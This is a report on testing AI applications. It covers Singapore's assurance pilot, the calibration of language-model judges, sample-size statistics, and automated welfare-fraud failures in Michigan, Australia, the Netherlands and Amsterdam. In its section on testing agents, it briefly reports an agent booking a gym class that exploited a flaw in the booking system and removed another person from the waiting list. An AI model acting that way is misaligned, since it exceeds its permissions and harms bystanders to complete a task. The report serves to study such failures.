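Five pairs had trouble with slow or limited connections to the application, and five with confidentiality, privacy or security rules. Four couldn't see enough of the application's intermediate steps, which would have ruled out a test like Changi's. Four struggled to get time with experts, and three got different answers when they repeated the same test.

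### Language models as judges

Most testers used a language model to judge at least some of the output, and most used human reviewers. The exact numbers are uncertain. The text of the foundation's main report lists 14 testers who used a model and 13 who used human reviewers, but the table reverses those figures. The counts for rule-based checks also differ between the text and the table.

A judge receives the application's input and output with an instruction, such as "Decide whether this email promises a return, and explain why." It can process thousands of emails overnight and detect promises in wording that a search for fixed phrases would miss. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) warns that judges can give inconsistent answers, favour longer texts and share the failings they are meant to catch. In a guest article in the pilot report,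 Leigh Bates of PwC adds that a judge may favour output from its own family of models, though PwC had not seen this in its tests.

In the 2025 study of Penda Health's clinics, GPT-4.1's judgments showed a much larger fall in treatment errors than the physicians' did. The physicians also disagreed with one another, and a judge can't match all the experts when they give different answers.

To calibrate a judge, experts mark a sample of the outputs without seeing its verdicts, and the testers compare the two. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafted emails break a rule. The judge catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 38 of the 950 sound emails. It has flagged 78 emails, or 7.8%, when the true rate is 5%, and nearly half of its flags are wrong. If the testers know how often the judge errs in each direction, they can correct the total:

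True error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

= (7.8% − 4%) / (80% − 4%) = 5%

The correction fixes the overall figure but doesn't identify the ten bad emails the judge missed. It also depends on a good estimate of the catch rate. Experts who mark 100 randomly chosen emails will see only about five bad ones. If the judge caught four of the five, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The testers could add known bad emails to the sample, but invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

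The percentage of agreement alone would hide the problem. Because 95% of the emails are sound, a judge that passed every email would agree with the experts 95% of the time while missing every faulty one.

Bates goes too far in arguing that statistically meaningful results from human marking alone are "nearly impossible and impractical", since physicians marked thousands of records for the Penda study. But few organisations could pay for so much expert time. IMDA's advice to use judges to supplement experts, and to have experts check a smaller sample, is sensible for most deployers. Where a fixed rule is enough, as it was for much of the Changi test, a script is cheaper and gives the same answer every time.

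### How much a few hundred cases can prove

A test with no errors doesn't show that an application makes none. Suppose all 100 of Changi's recommendations had been correct. An application with an error rate of 3% would still get all 100 right about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the hospital could therefore conclude only that the true rate was no higher than about 3%. At that rate, if the hospital used the application for 5,000 patients a year, 150 of them could get the wrong advice.

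The upper limit for n cases without an error is:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

IMDA's Starter Kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more testing of unusual cases when the risk is higher. These minimums are high enough to find common faults but far too low to show that a dangerous error is rare.

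The pilot report also contains a mistake about rare errors. In a guest article, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI claims that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence. If each prompt has an independent chance p of causing a failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n prompts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 63%. Sets of 10,000 prompts would contain one failure on average, but more than a third of them would contain none. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,100 prompts. IMDA repeated the wrong figure in a footnote to the final Starter Kit. The correct figure strengthens Mohiuddin's argument that testing by sheer volume is impractical.

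Someone must also recognise the failures, of which there would be about nine among 92,100 prompts. A judge as good as the one in the email example would catch about seven of them, but would also raise roughly 3,700 false flags that people would have to read.

These calculations assume that the test cases resemble a random sample of real use. Testers learn much less from 10,000 rewordings of one question than from 10,000 different questions. Attackers' prompts help testers find weaknesses, but the share that succeed doesn't measure how often an application would fail for an ordinary passenger at Changi Airport.

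### The results the organisers did not see

IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how participants chose and ran their tests. They did not ask for the results, which may have made companies more willing to join. The pilot is therefore good evidence about how to test applications, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about how safe the 17 were. They can't tell how many did badly, or whether a deployer postponed a launch because of what its tester found.

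Changi's error rates are also confidential. Changi had an outside tester but published only the method. TORTUS, which tested its own product in Britain's AI Airlock, published figures that outsiders could question. A hospital considering a similar summariser can copy Changi's method but can't use its results to estimate how many errors to expect.

The pilot also couldn't show whether two testers would reach the same conclusion about the same application, because most applications had only one tester and the two who tested Changi Airport's chatbot used different methods. Participants asked for standards that would make results comparable. Enterprise Singapore, the government agency responsible for standards, has since proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard on benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

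### The sandbox and the Starter Kits

In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Tests last up to three months and end with a published case study. Applications must add to what the organisers know, and a test doesn't count as regulatory approval, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

The AI Verify Foundation (2026) reported that the programme had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. The latest 13 included a second application from Changi General Hospital, a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis, treatment and drug doses. The technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikornbank had an internal chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Staff may well type in all four ways, and a developer's test in standard Thai wouldn't show how well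 the chatbot handles the other three.

IMDA published the final version of its voluntary Starter Kit in January 2026, after more than 60 companies commented on the draft. The draft covered hallucination, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts, and the final version adds bias in decisions. The kit sets no universal pass mark, because a diagnostic tool needs a higher standard than a chatbot for general enquiries. IMDA offers advice on setting thresholds, but each organisation has to choose its own.

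The kit also recommends component testing, which checks an application's parts even when the final output looks right. An application may answer correctly even after its search retrieves irrelevant documents, just as Changi's application could give the right recommendation after misreading a polyp.

Intermediate steps matter even more for agents, which act as well as write. On 14 October 2026 IMDA released a second kit for testing them. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes an agent in Australia assigned to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only for a booking might have passed the agent. Under the new kit, testers also examine which tools and information an agent used, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

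### Who tests the testers

A hospital that can't test an application itself may also struggle to judge the firm it hires to do so. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers may simply run public benchmarks or generic attacks against a client's system (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). Leung sells customised tests, but the pilot supports his point, since its participants rarely found public benchmarks suitable for their main risks.

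The AI Verify Foundation now accredits testing firms. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) names the first five, announced on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation is free, lasts a year and covers specific kinds of test, so a firm accredited to test chatbots for harmful content isn't necessarily competent to check medical summaries.

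The criteria in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, cover technical skill, finances, track record and capacity but don't mention independence from clients. In the sandbox, deployers and testers choose each other through commercial discussions. A tester that wants more work from a client has a reason to keep its criticism mild, and if the results stay confidential, nobody else can tell.

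Britain has similar difficulties. PwC describes a shortage of skilled people, missing standards and limited access to information. It also reports that the government plans an £11 million fund for new testing tools and methods. Funding and accreditation should increase the supply of competent testers, but even a good test covers only the version the tester examined.

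## Automated fraud and debt findings in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands

Between 2013 and 2019, public agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands accused people of fraud they had not committed or demanded money they did not owe. The agencies could have found much of the trouble without a specialist tester, by reading a few dozen case files by hand. Only the Dutch agency used machine learning. Michigan's system appears to have matched records by fixed rules, and Australia's divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

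### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, hoping to work faster, reduce fraud and raise revenue. The exact process isn't public, but Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* pieces together the main steps from court documents and interviews with lawyers. The software searched the records of employers and claimants and flagged people for possible fraud. It then sent them a questionnaire on the benefits website, in a mailbox that many had no reason to check. They had ten days to reply before the agency sent a letter charging them with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. In most cases, no employee reviewed the file at any stage.

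Two records can differ even when a claimant has reported everything correctly. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other eight weeks and correctly reports no wages. If the agency knows only her total for the quarter and spreads it evenly, she seems to have earned $500 a week and hidden $4,000. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, so even a real discrepancy doesn't prove it, and neither does a failure to reply by someone who never saw the questionnaire.

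According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, documents obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that the $47 million system also had a problem importing data, so the agency often accused people without all the information it needed.

The state later reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. It found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement (Associated Press, 2017). By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872 (47.5%). State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of those reversals to averaging wages over a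 quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.

Some people may have misreported their wages even though the agency overturned the findings against them. The agency reversed an averaging case unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers didn't. But without those figures, the agency had no basis for a fraud finding. The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways, so the drop from 93% to 47.5% doesn't measure how much the staff helped. The 47.5% rate still shows that involving some staff was a weak safeguard, probably because they relied on the same averages.

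Checking a small sample by hand before launch would have caught this. At the error rate of the automatic cases, about 28 of 30 randomly chosen findings would have been wrong. Even at an error rate of 47.5%, the chance that ten random findings would all be correct is about one in 600. The agency could have run the software on live claims for a month without sending letters, and had experienced staff investigate some of the flags.

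The best-known warnings came after launch. In August 2015 Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, told Michigan Public that the system was catching many innocent people. The agency stopped making automatic findings that month. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), US Representative Sander Levin said the fully automated process violated federal law. Associated Press reported that the state moved the agency's director to another job in January 2017. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that a $20 million settlement came after a wait of nearly nine years.

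### How Robodebt created debts by averaging

Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar mistake with annual incomes. Its scheme, which became known as Robodebt, began in 2015 and looked for overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records, and often used an average to work out what they owed:

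Assumed income per fortnight = annual income / 26

In a simplified example, a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all. He then loses his job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
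|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent debt is A$5,850, although he owes nothing. If another man had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hidden it while claiming, his debt would be real, but his tax record would show the same A$26,000. An agency can't tell the two men apart from the annual total. Averaging works fairly well for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings have just changed.

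The department treated the difference between the records as grounds for a debt unless the recipient could disprove it, when it could have simply asked the recipient about the difference. This reversed the burden of proof, since a creditor normally has to show that a debt exists. Someone who received a letter in 2017 might have needed payslips from 2011, perhaps from a café that had since closed. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that the notices went out without human oversight.

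### The warnings Australia ignored

In 2022 the Australian government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence. The commission found that the department's use of income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Its final report called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The report also linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

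Legal review should have stopped Robodebt. Government lawyers raised the legal problem in 2014, before the launch, but the proposal went to cabinet without their warning. The commission heard that officials ignored serious questions about legality, and it found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023). The government hoped to save billions of dollars, which gave it a strong reason not to ask about legality again.

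The government continued the Robodebt scheme until November 2019, despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Outside watchdogs didn't stop it either. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the commission's report includes damning comments on the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

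The Australian government wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Under a 2020 settlement, it agreed to return the money, drop about A$400 million in further demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The victims' lawyers went back to court after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

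The Robodebt compensation is still not entirely settled. The company that financed the class action has appealed over its share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government also plans a law to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests, so that the payments don't reduce anyone's benefits.

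### What the Dutch risk model did

The Dutch state helps parents pay for childcare. It pays in advance and checks later, which allows both mistakes and fraud. In 2013, the benefits service was under pressure to be stricter after a gang had claimed benefits in the names of people it brought from Bulgaria. That year the service introduced a self-learning risk model for childcare and rent benefits.

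Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the responsible minister to parliament, explains how the model worked. Staff trained it on thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. Every month it gave each new or changed application a score between 0 and 1, based on indicators such as income, number of children and the distance from home to childcare. More than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials examined as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, without knowing the score or the reason for selection. Selection could delay a family's first payment by several months, although the model never decided whether the family was entitled to the benefit.

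One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised an applicant's score, though never by enough on its own to get someone selected. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported on this in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. It could document the indicator's use in childcare cases from March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax service, which then ran the benefits service, said the indicator had been in use since 2013. A foreign parent's entitlement depends on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that. The authority concluded that a less intrusive check was possible and that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

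The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reached the same conclusion about fraud investigators who had searched for applicants by nationality. It also found that the tax service had unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, though the model did not use them. In 2017 the tax service had told the authority that it held no such data and did not select people by nationality, and it did not correct that statement until 2019. The authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million and published the decision.

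The service removed the childcare indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. But another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was included to show how long they had been in the country, and was the kind of proxy Upstart's monitor looked for. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) reports that officials had examined about 79,000 people selected by the model, and that single people, people on low incomes and those without Dutch nationality were over-represented. Low earners receive the largest benefits, which explains part of the pattern, but the ministry could not rule out bias.

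Comparing the selected applicants with all applicants would have revealed this in the first month. The deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013. After the service explained it, he accepted that the rules were not discriminatory by design but said they could be in practice, which was a reason to measure their effect. Staff evaluated the model's technical performance and the money it brought in, but the ministry admits that they gave too little thought to its purpose and its results as a whole. Managers adopted the privacy assessment in March 2021, eight months after permanently shutting the model down.

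### What Dutch rules and officials did

The worst financial harm came after selection. Under the service's "all-or-nothing" approach, parents who failed to pay a small part of their own contribution could lose the whole benefit. For example, a family with childcare costs of €12,000 and benefits of €10,000 should pay €2,000 itself. If it pays only €1,800, it must repay the full €10,000 under the all-or-nothing approach, but only about €167 if the service reduces the benefit in proportion to the costs paid.

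Officials could also label parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could bar them from a personal repayment plan. In some periods, a debt above a certain amount was enough for the label. Of the 26,054 childcare applications selected by the model, 3,085 (12%) led to this label.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits service with two outside professors as validators, tested whether officials were harsher with the families the model selected. It compared 600 of these childcare cases with 600 that the service had selected because the benefit was large, and found that treatment was similar. Some people were included because they were already recognised as victims of the scandal. Among the other applicants, the state had recognised 146 of 500 in the model's group as victims, and 145 of 500 in the comparison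 group. The researchers chose the cases to cover particular outcomes, so these figures don't give the share of victims among all applicants. The researchers also did not check whether each decision was right. But the study is fairly good evidence that the model influenced which families officials examined, while the rules and the officials determined how badly those families suffered.

The parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"; Tweede Kamer, 2020) severely criticised the rules and found that the government, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. It did not examine the risk model, which was outside its remit.

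The right check here was a legal review of proportionality, and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had effectively done one in 2004. It recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused because the service had to process so many payments that it needed to work like a machine. In August 2013 civil servants warned that full recovery was a heavy punishment for parents who had made an innocent mistake. When the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017, officials regarded it as an isolated case, already dealt with. The administrative courts had upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years, so the service could claim that it was following the law.

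### When notice and appeal fail

All three agencies gave people some way to object, but an appeal protects people only if they know about the accusation, can answer it and have a reasonable chance of winning. Current US federal rules on high-impact AI also call for a way to appeal, but having an appeal process doesn't show that it works.

Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, appeals upheld only 8% of fraud findings, and in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they couldn't appeal in time. In the Dutch study, officials sent 448 letters asking childcare applicants in the model's group for information, and in 221 cases got no reply or an incomplete one. They sent a reminder in only 71 of those cases, and in 14 of 197 in the comparison group, although the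 law required one before they stopped a benefit. When about half the recipients don't answer properly, an agency should first check whether its letters are the problem.

Appeal statistics are also easy to misread. Imagine an agency that makes 1,000 findings, of which 50 people appeal and 46 win. It can report that it reversed only 4.6% of its findings, even though it lost 92% of appeals. Neither figure is the true error rate, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But losing 92% of appeals is a good reason to pause and check a random sample of the findings that weren't appealed. Michigan's later review found almost the same error rate among people who mostly hadn't appealed.

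Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that many first-level tribunal decisions in Australia rejected income averaging. These decisions were unpublished and applied only to the person who had appealed, so the department could cancel that person's debt and keep using the same method on thousands of others. Somebody needed the authority to stop the whole scheme once the department had lost a certain number of appeals.

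Dutch parents faced the opposite problem, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The service itself did uphold 46 of the 67 objections and requests for revision in the study's model group. But parents who had lost their whole allowance over a small unpaid contribution had little to gain from pointing out that the sum was small.

### Failures of policy or of technology

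Defenders of automation can reasonably argue that the software was not the main cause of the harm. A clerk doing the same averaging with a calculator would have produced the same unlawful debts in Australia. Dutch officials treated families just as harshly when they selected them by the size of their benefit, and Michigan's agency had to reverse nearly half of the reviewed cases in which staff took part. Replacing the software would not have fixed the averaging in Australia or added a hardship clause to the Dutch rules.

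Even so, automation let agencies accuse people with much less effort. An official who has to phone an employer before raising each debt will soon hear that the person worked for only half the year. If software raises the debt without a phone call, the agency saves the official's time but never hears that explanation. The technology also did some harm of its own. The Dutch model made people without Dutch nationality more likely to face an investigation, and Michigan's system worked from incomplete data.

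The objection is therefore mostly right about the causes, but it doesn't justify testing only the software. Robodebt's program divided by 26 correctly, so a tester who checked only the calculation would have passed it. Testing the whole application means also checking the legal rule, the letter and the staff's response.

The Dutch figures show how misleading a technical measure can be. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of the applications that the model selected. As a positive predictive value, that is far higher than any of the sepsis alerts achieved, but officials counted a missing document as an error and often stopped a benefit without sending the reminder. A model with better safeguards, like the one Amsterdam later tried to build for welfare, might have chosen people more fairly. But under the all-or-nothing rules, a more accurate model would have found more parents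 with small paperwork mistakes, and the service would have taken back their whole benefit too.

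## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

In 2019, the year the childcare benefits scandal came to light, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted the model to be fairer and more accurate than its staff. It tested the model for bias, consulted outsiders and ran a live pilot in 2023, then stopped that November because it could not be sure that the model didn't discriminate.

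Outsiders can follow most of this work. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. When Lighthouse Reports requested the records in January 2023, the city immediately handed over code and documents. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this arrangement was, to the reporters' knowledge, the first of its kind. The reporters had to trust the city's totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the differences didn't change the overall findings.

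### How Smart Check scored an application

An Amsterdam caseworker normally reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit homes unannounced. Payment may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures cited in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them, so it wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first screening. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

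Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

Total = baseline + f₁(assets) + f₂(number of addresses) + ...

The model converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the baseline is −0.4, an applicant's assets add 0.3 and their four past addresses add 0.5. The total of 0.4 converts to a score of 0.60. Smart Check flagged anyone above 0.56, so it would have flagged this applicant, and a caseworker could see that the addresses had raised the score most.

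Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model's 15 inputs, which included earlier benefit applications, assets and addresses. Breaking a score down by input makes the model easier to question, but it can't show whether having four addresses is a good reason to suspect someone. That depends on the past cases the model learned from.

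### What the training labels recorded

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Each had a label for whether the case had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. If investigators saw a missing bank statement as careless in one applicant and suspicious in another, the model could learn to do the same.

The city also had labels only for people whom staff had chosen to investigate, just as a lender knows the outcomes only of the loans it made. More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

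This kind of selection can distort a model in a surprising direction. In the invented example below, both groups make serious errors equally often, but caseworkers are quicker to suspect group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants with a serious error | 50 | 50 |
| Investigated | 100 | 50 |
| Errors found | 40 | 30 |
| Investigations that found an error | 40% | 60% |

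If caseworkers send in weak cases from group A and most of those people turn out to have done nothing wrong, a model trained on the 150 investigations would learn that group B is riskier. Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam, where caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, while the first model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people and men. Biased labels could also have had this effect.

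### The safeguards and the people who objected

The developers left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age. They also left out postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The city carried out several impact assessments, including a human rights assessment known by its Dutch initials, IAMA. Data School's *Algoritmes in actie* (2025) explains that the IAMA guides an organisation through a discussion of why it wants an algorithm, how the algorithm and its data work, and what role people play. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

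*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, describes three human checks. One enforcement employee decided whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone from another department decided on the benefit. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too readily.

The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, met with the developers three times and in March 2022 asked the city to stop the whole project. It argued that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, which presents the city's account, the council also considered the use of age as a risk factor discriminatory and objected to the lack of democratic control.

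The developers removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. The consultation improved the model but gave recipients no real influence over whether the city should build it. Elected city councillors had even less influence, because they first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

### Bias in the first model

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The city then calculated the false positive share, which is the share of each group that the model had wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

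People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Leaving nationality out of the model had not prevented the differences by nationality, presumably because other inputs differ between nationalities. The city found these differences because it kept nationality data for testing.

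Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The test revealed that the existing process had its own biases.

### Why one equal error rate leaves another unequal

Lighthouse Reports published several error rates for the first model. The first two columns below convert them to numbers per 1,000 people. The last column shows the result of a hypothetical correction that brings wrongful flags of non-Dutch people down to the Dutch level without losing any correct flags.

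| Per 1,000 people | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 470 | 597 | 597 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 530 | 403 | 403 |
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 354 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 | 137 |
| Wrong flags as a share of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people not investigation-worthy | 25.9% | 43.9% | 34.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | 27.9% |

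The correction equalises the city's chosen measure. But a non-Dutch person who gave no cause for investigation still has a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch person in the same position. Flags against Dutch people are also more often wrong than flags against non-Dutch people, and that gap has grown from about 6 percentage points to 12.

The city could instead equalise the false positive rate, which is the chance that someone who gave no cause for investigation is flagged, between Dutch and non-Dutch people. Wrongful flags of non-Dutch people would then have to fall to 104 per 1,000, and Dutch people would face a larger share of the needless investigations.

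The conflict follows from a formula:

False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × d / (1 − d) × sensitivity

Here p is the share of the group that is investigation-worthy, and d is the share of flags that are wrong. If two groups have the same d and the same sensitivity but a different p, their false positive rates must differ. If 47% of one group and 60% of the other were investigation-worthy, the second group's false positive rate would be about 1.7 times the first's.

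Reducing bias by one definition does not always increase it by another, although Lighthouse Reports states that it does. The correction in the table also narrows the gap in how often the model flags each group, from about 18 percentage points to 14. The formula shows only that these rates cannot all be equal at once when the groups differ and the model makes mistakes.

The 47% and 60% also come from investigators' judgements, so part of the difference may be bias. Both percentages are high, which suggests that they describe people who had already been investigated, so the gap among all applicants may be quite different.

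The city's choice was defensible because needless investigations cause the harm it most wanted to avoid. A court might still judge the gaps differently. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) reports that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far fairness measures match the legal test for discrimination.

### Reweighting past cases

The developers tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose there are 100 cases from people with a non-Western nationality, of which 60 are investigation-worthy, and 100 from people with a Western one, of which 40 are. The developers could use these weights:

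| | Non-Western | Western |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an investigation-worthy case | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Weight of any other case | 1.25 | 0.83 |

Each group now has the equivalent of 50 cases worth investigating and 50 others, so the model no longer learns that one group is riskier overall.

Reweighting almost eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western nationalities. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved extra scrutiny. Amsterdam wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost every sensitive characteristic. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains that claim and omits the pilot's results.

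Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had also increased the bias against full-time parents. The first model was already more likely to wrongly flag them than other people. The city had not checked for bias based on parenthood.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testing can't rule this out, because the groups soon become too small as characteristics are combined. Six yes-or-no characteristics produce 64 combinations, so 1,600 applicants would average only 25 per combination.

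### The live pilot

The city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications in the spring and summer of 2023, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. According to the reporters, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and a flagged application was hardly more likely to deserve investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch people were now more likely than non-Dutch people to be wrongly flagged.

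Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for new applicants, because far fewer of them needed investigation than in the training data. Suppose 7% of new applicants need investigation and the model performs as the first version did for Dutch people, with a sensitivity of 44% and a false positive rate of 26%. About 89% of its flags would then be wrong, compared with 40% among the past cases. A higher threshold would produce fewer flags, but the low threshold doesn't necessarily explain why the bias reversed.

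A correction based on historical data can also overshoot. Reweighting changes how the model treats inputs such as the number of addresses, based on how those inputs related to nationality among people staff had investigated. New applicants include many people staff would never have chosen to investigate. If the number of addresses is less closely related to nationality among new applicants, the same correction may push scores too far the other way.

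Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a rate about 22% higher for women. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, the gap would occur by chance only about one time in 30.

The city reached a more favourable conclusion than the reporters. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, its final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, because a model that flags more people and is hardly more often right must also wrongly flag more people.

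The reporters' account is better documented, because they published their code and the totals behind it. But the comparison between the model and staff is weak in both accounts. The reporters' article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, while their published method states that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare them. Having a second group of caseworkers screen the same applications without seeing the scores would have settled how the model compared with staff.

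### Three readings of the decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. Staff had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but he later told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to defend a pilot with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Assurance arguably worked in Amsterdam, because the city looked for bias, found it in a limited pilot and stopped before Smart Check affected many more people. Michigan and Australia kept their systems running for years despite much clearer warnings. But the pilot didn't need to affect anyone. The city had already tested the first model without consequences for applicants, and it could have tested the reweighted model the same way on new applications, as hospitals do when they run a sepsis alert silently.

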